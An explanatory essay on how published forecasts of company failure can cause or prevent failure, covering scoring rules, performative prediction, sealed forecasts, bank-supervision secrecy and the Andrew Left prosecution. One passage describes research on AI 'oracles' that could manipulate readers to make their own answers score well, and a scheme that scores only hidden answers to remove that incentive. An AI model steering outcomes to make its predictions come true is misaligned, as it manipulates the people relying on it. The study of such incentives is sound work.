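The best-known measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 30% chance of failure scores 0.49 if the company fails and 0.09 if it survives.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) score on average by publishing the probability she believes. Suppose she thinks a company has a 30% chance of failing. If she publishes 30%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she lowers it to 10% to please the company, or raises it to 50% to get attention, she expects 0.25.

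More generally, if the true risk is q and she publishes f, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the company is. It is zero if the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the risk is 50%. The second part is her own error. She can't change q, so she can only improve her score by moving f towards it.

This argument assumes that she cannot change q. Boeken and colleagues note that most work on scoring rules takes this for granted, though John McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

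### How a forecaster can gain by steering

If the true risk after publication is g(f), the expected score becomes g(1 − g) + (f − g)², and the forecaster influences both terms. The table applies this formula to two companies from the discussion of correct public forecasts, one whose lenders leave if the forecast is bad and one that is rescued only if the forecast is above 50%.

| Company | Published forecast | True risk after publication | Expected Brier score |
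|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous lenders | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Nervous lenders | 37.1% | 37.1% | 0.233 |
| Nervous lenders | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Possible rescue | 10% | 60% | 0.49 |
| Possible rescue | 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Possible rescue | 51% | 10% | 0.258 |
| Possible rescue | 60% | 10% | 0.34 |

For the company with nervous lenders, 5% and 80% are both correct once published, but the forecaster scores more than three times as well with 5%. This gives her a reason to reassure the lenders, but it is only luck that this suits the company. If the lenders' panic pushed the risk to 98% instead of 80%, a forecast of 98% would score 0.0196, which is better still, and she would do best by predicting failure and causing it. The Brier score favours whichever outcome is closer to certain. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.09, so the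 score would give the newspaper no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open.

For the company that might be rescued, a forecaster gets her best expected score by publishing 50%, although the true risk of failure is then 60%. If she published 51%, the company would be rescued and the risk would fall to 10%, but her expected score would be 0.008 points worse. If she cared only about her score, she would publish 50% and leave the company with six times the risk of failure.

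These two examples involve large reactions, but small ones also cause trouble. Suppose a company's only correct public forecast is 30%, and each extra point of forecast adds 0.3 points of risk. If the forecaster publishes 30%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she publishes 15%, the true risk falls to 25.5% and she expects 0.201. She gets a better score despite understating the risk by more than ten points, because the lower forecast reduces the risk and makes the outcome easier to predict.

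Under the Brier score, if the reaction is smooth, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by the strength of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here the gap is 0.3 × 35, or 10.5 percentage points. Forecasters therefore have the least incentive to misreport when a company's chances are about even.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem isn't limited to the Brier score. For any strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest answer gets the best expected score, there are reactions for which a correct public forecast exists but doesn't score best. If the reactions are smooth and vary at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct. They also simulated 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line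 distance between the two sets of five numbers. This suggests that the problem isn't negligible, but it isn't an estimate of the problem's size, because nobody knows whether real lenders' reactions are as strong as the simulated ones.

### Can a better rule remove the temptation?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in theory, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the true risk if there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Under these rules, the reward for accuracy grows exponentially with the stated probability, so any gain from steering the outcome is small compared with the penalty for the error that steering requires.

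This makes the stakes very uneven. To keep the error below one point for the company in the last example, such a rule would have to penalise a small misstatement about 150 times as heavily when the true risk is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. They prove that every rule that achieves the same accuracy has a similar defect.

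When several forecasts would be correct, these rules also leave the choice among them to the designer, who can set up the rule so that the forecaster does best with either the highest or the lowest. For the company with nervous lenders, the designer would in effect decide whether the forecaster aims for 5% or 80%. No rule of this kind covers the possible rescue, because the risk there jumps by 50 points at once and the forecaster's influence isn't limited in the way the proof requires.

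Oesterheld and colleagues prove that once there are three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength. A forecast of when a company will run out of money can easily have three outcomes, such as "in the first half of 2027", "in the second half" and "later or never". A scorer can reduce them to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the company will run out by 13 July 2027, but then a company that fails on 14 July counts the same as one that never fails. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each half-year doesn't help, since lenders will read all the answers together and each answer can affect whether the others come true.

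Another approach is to stop rewarding forecasters for influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues consider prediction markets, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a forecast. If each trader has only a small effect on the price, nobody gains much by steering the outcome, and the price ends up close to a correct forecast. But if forecasts of 5% and 80% would both prove correct, the price could settle near either. A market in one company's failure might also have few traders, and a single large trader would again have a reason to steer the outcome.

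### Scoring conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast, such as a 60% risk of failure without a rescue and 10% with one, avoids some of this. Boeken and colleagues find that it is safe only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated condition, here the minister's decision. If the forecast also drives away customers, the 60% may be wrong as soon as it is published.

Even when the condition captures everything, ordinary scoring rules can reward a lie. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that is easy to apply to a company. Suppose the owners must choose between two rescue plans. Plan A gives the company a 50% chance of survival and plan B gives it 25%, and the owners will pick whichever plan the forecaster rates higher. If she tells the truth, they choose plan A, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she instead gives plan A a 20% chance and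 plan B its true 25%, they choose plan B, and her expected score improves to 0.19. The lie halves the company's chance of survival, and her forecast for plan A is never tested because the owners didn't choose it.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general and that ordinary scoring rules can fail even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. They offer two remedies.

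One option is to reward the forecaster according to how things turn out for the person who acts on the forecast. If she gets one point when the company survives, she expects 0.5 points from steering the owners to plan A and 0.25 from steering them to plan B, so she no longer gains by misleading them. But she could still exaggerate the company's chance of survival under plan A, calling it 90% instead of 50%, without losing any points. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that she would never recommend the worse plan to get it.

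This method works well for an adviser with one client, but a public forecast has many readers who want different things. For example, a lender who would rather be repaid early doesn't share the owners' interest in the company's survival. The method also gives the forecaster a financial stake in the company, much like the small fee that Manso suggests borrowers should pay rating agencies. Readers may reasonably worry that she will play down bad news.

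The other remedy is to score only the forecaster's error and ignore how unpredictable the company was. This requires several outcomes under the same condition. If she published the same forecast f for n similar companies and a share p of them failed, the estimate of her squared error is

(p − f)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck. Suppose she publishes 5% for 100 companies and five fail, or publishes 80% for 100 others and eighty fail. Both results give her a score within 0.002 of zero, so she no longer gains by choosing the more predictable group. If she publishes 50% for 100 companies that then get no rescue and sixty fail, her score is about 0.008, which reflects a real error. (Individual scores can come out slightly below zero, because the correction is only right on average.)

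The formula needs at least two outcomes for each condition, because with one company it divides by zero. A rating agency could use it, but a newsletter writer who has made only one prediction couldn't. And since forecasts of 5% and 80% now score equally well for the company with nervous lenders, the forecaster's score gives no reason to prefer either one, even though one would harm the company.

Competition between forecasters might work with fewer cases. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes scoring forecasters against one another, so that one gains only what another loses. If a forecaster steers the owners towards the predictable plan B, the question becomes easier for her rivals too, so she gains no advantage over them. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to influence the decision. In a simple simulation, it also made the forecasts more accurate. The method needs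 at least two forecasters who know enough to compete, and it would presumably fail if they privately agreed to steer their readers.

### "Out of cash by mid-2027 if no new money is raised"

Conditional forecasts about real companies are usually harder to score than the choice between two plans. Suppose an analyst had written in January 2026 that OpenAI would run out of cash by mid-2027 if it raised no new money. OpenAI then raised money in March, so we can't know whether the forecast was right. Most forecasts of this type become untestable in the same way, because companies that are short of cash spend much of their time trying to raise more.

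A scorer can still check the parts of the forecast that the new money doesn't affect. "Forty million in cash will last 16 months" implies that the company will use up 2.5 million a month. If its accounts six months later show that it used up 24 million instead of the implied 15 million, the forecaster underestimated its spending, whether or not investors have since put in more money. But a company that raises money often decides to spend faster, so the scorer also has to judge how much of the extra spending would have happened anyway.

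The condition also covers only one way a forecast can do harm. Customers and staff may leave, which uses up cash even if funding doesn't change. In Boeken and colleagues' terms, the forecast then affects the outcome by a route outside the condition. The analyst could add more conditions, such as "and if revenue and staff numbers hold up". Each one leaves the forecast fewer ways to affect whether it proves correct, but also makes it less likely that all the conditions will be met and the forecast can be tested.

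The analyst also has to set a minimum amount that counts as new money. Otherwise, a bank loan of one million would excuse a wrong forecast about a company that spends billions.

### Performative prediction

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when banks, schools and websites began to act on the predictions of machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from past data. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named it performative prediction. In one of their examples, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The model was trained on data from before the bank used it, so the data don't reflect this effect.

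"Performative Prediction" distinguishes between two goals that are the same when predictions have no effect. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no available model scores better when each model's effect on the data is counted. For a published probability under the Brier score, a stable forecast is a fixed point. In the example of the company whose correct forecast is 30%, the stable forecast is 30% and the optimal one is 15%. Most users call the optimal model better because it makes smaller errors. For a company, "better" is misleading, since the model may have got its score by changing the outcome.

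Perdomo gives an extreme case. Suppose a company's true risk always ends up one percentage point from the published forecast, on the side nearer 50%. A forecaster who chooses at random between forecasts near 50%, as in the earlier example of 100 companies, is right on average but scores 0.25. If she publishes 0%, the risk is 1%, and if she publishes 100%, the risk is 99%. Either forecast gives her an average score of 0.01, even though the company will almost certainly survive after the first and fail after the second.

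The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the new data, publish again and repeat. The 2020 work showed that this process settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough and the scoring rule is well behaved. Research in 2026 has mostly addressed what to do when people react strongly.

A single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that, for many common learning methods, a forecaster who picks at random among the models the method produces is still stable, however people react. The result also holds when several forecasters publish at once. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reaches stability with exponentially fewer rounds of publication. That would matter a great deal for forecasts of failure, because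 every trial round publishes numbers about real companies.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two revisions are enough to learn how the outcome reacts to the forecast, if the outcome is a fixed component plus a constant multiple of the forecast. In the example of the company whose owners put in more money the worse the forecast is, the forecaster publishes 60% and sees a risk of 30%, then publishes 30% and sees a risk of 45%. Her forecast fell by 30 points and the risk rose by 15, so each extra point of forecast lowers the risk by half a point. Without any forecast, the risk would be 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60%. The correct public forecast is therefore 60/1.5 = 40%, which she can publish straight away instead of revising towards it.

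This assumes that the reaction follows a straight line and doesn't change over time, and that she can see the true risk after each forecast, which in practice requires many similar companies. Hardt shows that two revisions are no longer enough if the reaction changes over time. With the nervous lenders, whose reaction isn't a straight line, a forecaster who started at 60% would see a risk of 80%, publish 80%, see 80% again, and never discover that 5% would also have been correct.

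Fewer studies examine how certain a forecaster can be once retraining settles. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the strength of the reaction to a forecast determines both whether retraining settles and whether the forecaster can give reliable margins of error. These methods are of little use to an analyst writing about a single company.

### Sealed forecasts

The simplest way to stop a forecast from affecting the outcome is to keep it secret until the outcome is known. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009), researchers predicted when various bubbles would end but at first published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, a short code computed from its contents. They released each set of forecasts after about six months, and anyone could then recompute the codes to confirm that nobody had altered the documents. The researchers gave liability,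 ethics and speculation as their reasons for waiting.

Sealing also makes it easy for a forecaster to cheat by sealing ten contradictory predictions and opening only the one that came true. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) therefore requires reporting every case, successful or not. It identified 27 bubbles and gave windows of likely end dates for 25 of them. The same method would work for predictions of company failures, as long as the forecaster published the number of sealed documents along with their fingerprints.

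Scoring a sealed forecast measures whether the forecaster can tell which companies would fail if she said nothing, not how accurate she would be in public. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate the difference with a small simulation. They wanted to design an AI system that only answers questions and has no reason to manipulate its readers. Their solution was to hide some of its answers at random and score it only on those.

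In one experiment, a simple program was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies and scored only on predictions that were kept hidden. When a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. The program's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 with the prediction hidden and the program publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The correct public prediction was 10.5, which can't be learned from hidden predictions alone.

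Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if someone hides one forecast and then asks a second forecaster the same question, the first forecast no longer predicts what would happen without any forecasts. Likewise, an analyst who seals her prediction while five others publish theirs is predicting what will happen after those five are published.

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) raises a more basic objection to forecasts made as if nobody will read them. Once somebody reads such a forecast, its premise is false, so it describes the wrong world. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, when her investors will also see the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each become accurate if announced. A forecaster who picks one of these numbers is therefore deciding the company's future on grounds that the question didn't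 supply.

Heitzig proposes publishing a range instead of a single number, according to a rule fixed in advance, so that the forecaster has no choice to make. For the company with nervous lenders, a version of the rule that includes every number that would prove correct if published would give 5% to 80%. This range reflects how much the outcome depends on the lenders, but most lenders would find it useless. Heitzig also notes that ranges are hard to score with a proper scoring rule, which would make it harder to evaluate the forecaster.

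### Comparing published with unpublished forecasts

A forecaster could measure the effect of her own forecasts by writing honest forecasts for a large group of companies and publishing a random half of them. The difference between the two halves' failure rates would be the inducement effect. This is less drastic than giving warnings to random companies, because she would believe every forecast she published.

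Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, work out how many cases such a test needs. They study predictions assigned at random, but the calculation is the same for any two randomly chosen groups. To detect a rise in failures from 30% to 50%, the forecaster would need at least 47 companies in each half. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.3%, about the smallest effect in the auditing estimates, would take about 9,700 in each half. That is nearly as many yearly records as Papakostas and colleagues collected for all listed American companies over 15 years. At these minimums, the expected difference only just reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

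Gower-Winter and Krempl call the combinations of effect and sample size that a test can't detect "regions of indistinguishability". Many real effects on company failure probably fall within them. The calculation also assumes that the effect is the same for every company. If publication caused ten companies to fail and saved ten others, the two halves would have similar failure rates. And a well-known agency can't easily withhold forecasts for half its companies, because lenders may treat a missing forecast as a bad sign.

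### Dates, moved deadlines and false alarms

Most published forecasts of failure come from people who will never run an experiment or seal a document. Readers can still score these forecasts fairly if the forecaster says beforehand what would make her right. A forecaster who predicts that a company will "fail" should name the event (such as a missed payment, a renegotiated loan or a bankruptcy filing), the date, and the source that will be used to check the outcome. She should also say whether a takeover counts, since a buyer could step in before the company runs out of money.

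If the date passes and the company is still solvent, the forecast was a miss, even if the forecaster has since announced a new date. Suppose a forecaster says every January that a company has an 80% chance of failing that year, a rival says 20% each time, and the company fails in the fifth year. Scored on the final year alone, she gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the rival gets 0.64 (lower is better). Over all five years, her average is 0.52 and the rival's is 0.16. Revising a forecast in response to news is sensible, and she should get credit if the new forecast is better, but the old one should still count in her record.

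Warnings that don't state a probability are harder to score. In the American data, about 18% of going concern opinions were followed by bankruptcy within a year. Treating each opinion as a forecast of 18% gives an average Brier score of 0.15, treating it as a forecast of 50% gives 0.25, and treating it as a prediction of certain failure gives 0.82. The auditors' phrase "substantial doubt" could support either of the first two readings, so the score depends mostly on which probability the scorer chooses.

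A warning that usually turns out to be wrong can still be worth having. Suppose a bank earns 6 on a loan of 100 if the company survives and loses 60 if it fails. At an 18% risk of failure, the bank loses about 6 on average, so it would do better to act on the warning even though most warned companies survive. But if every bank does this, some companies that would otherwise have survived will fail.

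A false alarm may be a warning that prompted a rescue. Ranking forecasters by the Brier score alone favors one who publishes a 50% chance of failure for companies that might be rescued over one who publishes 60%, even though publishing 60% would save about fifty more companies in every hundred.

But a forecaster can't take credit for every company that survives her warnings, or she could never be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to have her state in advance which response would change her forecast, for example "a 60% chance of failure, or 10% if the owners put in at least 30 million by June". If the owners put in the money and the company survives, the scorer uses the 10% forecast. If they don't and it survives anyway, the scorer uses the 60% forecast, and the warning counts against her. This still doesn't show that the owners acted because of what she wrote, since they may have already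 planned to put in the money. To find out, someone would have to ask them or check when they began raising it.

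## Should a damaging forecast be published?

A forecaster who believes that a company is heading for failure should usually publish, because lenders and investors can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. The case for publishing is weakest when the company's creditors can all withdraw their money at once. American rules roughly reflect this distinction, since bank supervisors keep the names of weak banks secret, while auditors must publish their doubts about other companies.

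### What readers gain

A lender who reads a warning and withdraws his money first is better off, but often only because someone else bears the loss. If 50 lenders pull out of the company with the half-finished plant, they get all their money back and the 50 who stay get 69% of theirs. The clearer gain is that investors who learn a company is doomed can put their next 10 million into a business that might survive.

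Publication can also expose fraud. In 2019, the German regulator BaFin banned short selling in Wirecard, a payments company, and filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists who had reported accounting problems there. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that 1.9 billion euros was missing, and investors who had bought shares after the reports and still held them lost money.

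Withholding a damaging forecast leaves some people better informed than others. Managers and main lenders usually know how bad a company's finances are, and large American institutional investors start selling about six months before an auditor's first warning. If nobody publishes, the people left holding the shares are mostly those with the fewest contacts.

### What a sound company can lose

The people who lose most from a false alarm are often least able to prepare for it. An investor can spread money over fifty companies, but an employee has one job, and a small supplier may sell most of what it makes to a single customer.

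Whether the gains outweigh these losses depends mainly on the inducement effect. In the earlier example, publishing warnings about 100 companies raises their risk of failing from 30% to 50%. Suppose each of the 30 companies that would have failed anyway would have wasted another 10 million of investors' money without a warning, and closing a company that would have survived destroys 50 million. The warnings then save 300 million and destroy 1,000 million. If they raised the risk by only two percentage points, they would still save 300 million but destroy only 100 million.

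The benefits and harms of publishing balance at six points. Papakostas and colleagues' estimates for auditors' warnings range from 0.3 to 10 points, so the evidence doesn't settle the question even for the kind of forecast that researchers have studied most closely. The calculation also leaves out companies that a warning saves, and counting them would favour publishing.

The forecaster may also profit from the damage, since a short seller can close the trade long before anyone learns whether the warning was justified.

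### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

Reputation is a poor check on forecasters when people act on their forecasts. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city. They repent, the city survives, and Jonah is angry. Similarly, a forecaster whose warning prompts a company's rescue can appear to have been wrong, and readers may ignore her next warning. Because self-fulfilling forecasts improve a forecaster's reputation and self-defeating ones damage it, a forecaster who cares about her reputation may keep quiet when a warning would help.

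A forecast can be self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later. Suppose a famous investor says that start-ups in some industry will earn poor returns. Within a month, share prices in the industry fall, which seems to prove him right. But a fund that had planned to back ten projects, with expected returns of 20%, 18%, 16% and so on down to 2%, now has only half the money. It backs the best five, and its average return rises from 11% to 16%, so after five years the forecast would look wrong.

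A rule that bans only harmful forecasts is hard to write because nobody can reliably identify them, even afterwards. Existing rules mostly regulate how people publish forecasts and what they must disclose.

| Who is publishing | Main rule |
|---|---|
| US bank supervisors | Publish the number and total assets of problem banks, but no names |
| Auditors of US companies | Publish any substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year |
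| Rating agencies in the EU | Tell the company at least one full working day before publishing its rating |
| Analysts at US brokerage firms | Certify that the report reflects their own views, and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Newsletter writers and politicians | No special rule, only the general law on fraud, manipulation and defamation |

### Keeping the names of weak banks secret

American supervisors rate each bank's finances and management from 1 (best) to 5, a score called the CAMELS rating. The FDIC generally puts banks rated 4 or 5 on its "problem list." The list had 47 banks in the second quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), about one in 90 of the 4,238 insured institutions the FDIC (2026) counted that quarter.

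The FDIC publishes the total assets of the banks on its problem list, and outsiders can sometimes use that figure to work out that a bank isn't on it. In July 2008, just after IndyMac closed, CNNMoney's *Bank 'problem list'* (2008) reported that the 90 banks on the first-quarter list had total assets of $26.3 billion. IndyMac had $32 billion in March, so it can't have been one of them. Publishing the names that spring would have frightened depositors at 90 other banks and falsely reassured IndyMac's.

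The total can also lead people to guess which banks are on the list. In the last quarter of 2021, the number of problem banks fell from 46 to 44, but their assets rose by almost 120 billion dollars, which S&P Global took to mean that one sizeable bank had joined the list. A law professor speculated publicly about which one it was, and bankregblog, in *The Problem Bank Mystery*, said it had "a pretty good guess" from public information. If three banks of about the right size had looked like candidates, two sound banks would have come under suspicion because the supervisors named nobody.

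The American Banker opinion piece *The FDIC's Badly Inaccurate Problem Bank List Should Be Shut Down* faults the list for including a big bank that stayed on it for more than four quarters in 2021 and 2022 and didn't fail. That is a poor test of the list, because supervisors list a bank partly so that they can push it to fix its problems, and a bank that recovers under pressure may be a success.

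Secrecy also has to cover good ratings. If banks could reveal their CAMELS ratings, those rated 1 would quickly do so, then those rated 2, and soon anyone could identify the weak banks as the ones that had not disclosed a rating. After some insurers began asking for the ratings before selling liability insurance for directors, the FDIC reminded banks that they may not reveal them except in very limited circumstances.

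The drawback of secrecy is that a leak does more damage. Few American banks fail in most years, so if the FDIC published every name each quarter, depositors would see that most listed banks survive, and a listing might frighten them less. Depositors who see a leaked name don't have that record to judge it by. The leak also suggests that someone thought the problem serious enough to break the law over. The risk of leaks may grow, because the FDIC proposed a rule in 2026 that would let banks share confidential supervisory information with affiliates and certain others without asking first.

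Keeping damaging forecasts secret seems the better choice for banks. In 1932, Congress insisted on publishing the names of borrowers from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government agency that lent to struggling American banks. Depositors took a bank's presence on the list as a sign of weakness, and banks became reluctant to ask for help. A leaked forecast occasionally harms one bank, whereas a list published every quarter would expose every bank on it to a possible run each time. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a manufacturer, because its lenders mostly have to wait until their loans fall due.

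### What the other rules achieve

Auditors have a duty, at least in principle, to issue a going concern opinion when one is warranted, so a client can't reasonably treat it as a hostile act. The duty also makes an opinion without such a warning somewhat reassuring, though less than it should be, because auditors are reluctant to warn.

The European rule on ratings gives the company a day to point out factual errors. It does little about the harm from an accurate rating, since a company that must post collateral after a downgrade can rarely raise it in a day. The timing rules are stricter for ratings of governments, which agencies must generally publish on a Friday after the markets close, on dates set in advance, so that investors have a weekend to read the reasons before they can trade. But fixed dates also mean that nervous investors know in advance when a downgrade might come.

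The United States adopted its rule for analysts in 2003, after investigators found that some analysts had privately mocked shares they recommended to the public. The rule targets insincerity, so it can't prevent harm from a sincere forecast of, say, an 80% risk of default for the company with nervous lenders.

### False rumours and manipulation

Several American states have laws against spreading false rumours about banks. In Texas, for example, it is a felony to knowingly circulate an untrue statement that is derogatory to a bank's financial condition. Whoever started the rumour about Merton's bank would be guilty if he knew it was false, but the depositors who repeated it in good faith would not. Such a law would also not have covered the warnings about IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank, because they were broadly true.

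Predictions are hard to prosecute as falsehoods, because most are neither true nor false until their date arrives. Prosecutors can look instead at the facts the forecaster cites and at what she implies about herself. US securities law forbids false statements of important facts and statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Under EU market abuse law, someone who takes a position in a share, comments on it in the media and then profits from the effect commits manipulation unless they properly disclose the conflict of interest when they comment.

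The leading American case on publishing damaging forecasts is the prosecution of Andrew Left, the short seller who called Evergrande insolvent. Prosecutors charged him in July 2024, and on 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him of one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him on four others. According to the Justice Department's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by trading against the positions he presented to the public, and hid his firm's financial ties to hedge funds.

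The prosecutors' main example is a favourable forecast. In November 2018, Left suggested to a portfolio manager that they "make some fast money" on Nvidia, then bought options that would expire three days later. He tweeted that his firm was buying the shares, then at about 144 dollars, and expected them to reach 165 before they fell to 120. Less than two hours later, when the price had reached 150 to 151, about a third of the rise he predicted, he had sold everything he held before the tweet, for a profit of at least 960,000 dollars.

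The short seller Andrew Left testified that he believed everything he wrote, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. This was a limited defence because the case didn't depend on his reports being untrue. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* notes that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised. It calls the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on his trading instead of on false research.

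Much of the argument was about the word "may" in Left's disclaimer, which said that he may trade at any time. The prosecutors replied that he knew he would, and should have said so. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that the judge's instructions to the jury on half-truths borrowed from a Supreme Court case about what companies must say when they sell shares to the public. Block told Institutional Investor (*After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*) that Left wasn't selling shares in his own company and owed no special duty to his Twitter followers.

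The jurors who convicted Left filled in an outdated form, on which they also found him guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that wasn't part of the trial. He requested a mistrial within days of the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). In late August 2026, he was awaiting sentencing, scheduled for August 31, and planned to appeal.

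In Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, fears that the verdict will scare short sellers "into silence". The effect probably depends on what they must do to stay within the law. If they only have to disclose more, the burden is small. Muddy Waters already warned readers that it would start closing most of its position as soon as it published, and it has since added "possibly all". If courts came to require short sellers to hold their positions until the price reached their target, most of the research would stop, because quick profits fund it and the wait could be long. Waiting for Evergrande's default, for example, would have taken nine years.

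### Can a truthful forecast be wrong to publish?

Neither the analysts' rule nor the law on false statements covers a forecaster who is honest, has no money at stake, and expects her warning to help bring a company down. Some people would say she does nothing wrong, because the lenders own the money and each of them decides freely whether to keep lending it. If she stays silent to protect the company's staff, she is deciding for the lenders that they should keep bearing a risk they don't know about.

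Withholding a damaging forecast would also undermine the forecaster's other forecasts, because lenders would come to read a missing one as bad news. The FDIC avoids this only because it names no banks, good or bad, and a forecaster whose job is to publish forecasts about named companies can't do the same.

The argument against publishing is that people are responsible for harm they can foresee, even when other people's choices bring it about. Someone who truthfully shouts that a theatre is on fire may still be wrong to do so if the fire is small, the exits are narrow and an usher nearby has an extinguisher. Similarly, a forecaster may be able to warn the managers or a regulator privately and give them time to act. But private warnings often fail, as those from Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

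Whether to publish a damaging forecast seems to depend mostly on how much it adds to what readers already know, how quickly creditors can withdraw their money, and whether anyone who could fix the problem would listen to a private warning. An analyst who finds a hidden loss at a company financed with ten-year bonds should publish it. Conditional wording makes a forecast more accurate but may not make it less frightening.

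Senator Schumer's letter about IndyMac is a harder case. Depositors could withdraw their money the same day, he was writing to the regulators who could act, and by his own account he revealed nothing new. On those grounds he should have kept the letter private. But IndyMac would very probably have failed anyway, and when it closed, the FDIC at first paid depositors only half of their money above the insured limit, which was generally $100,000. A customer with $150,000 who read about the letter and moved her money avoided losing up to $25,000.
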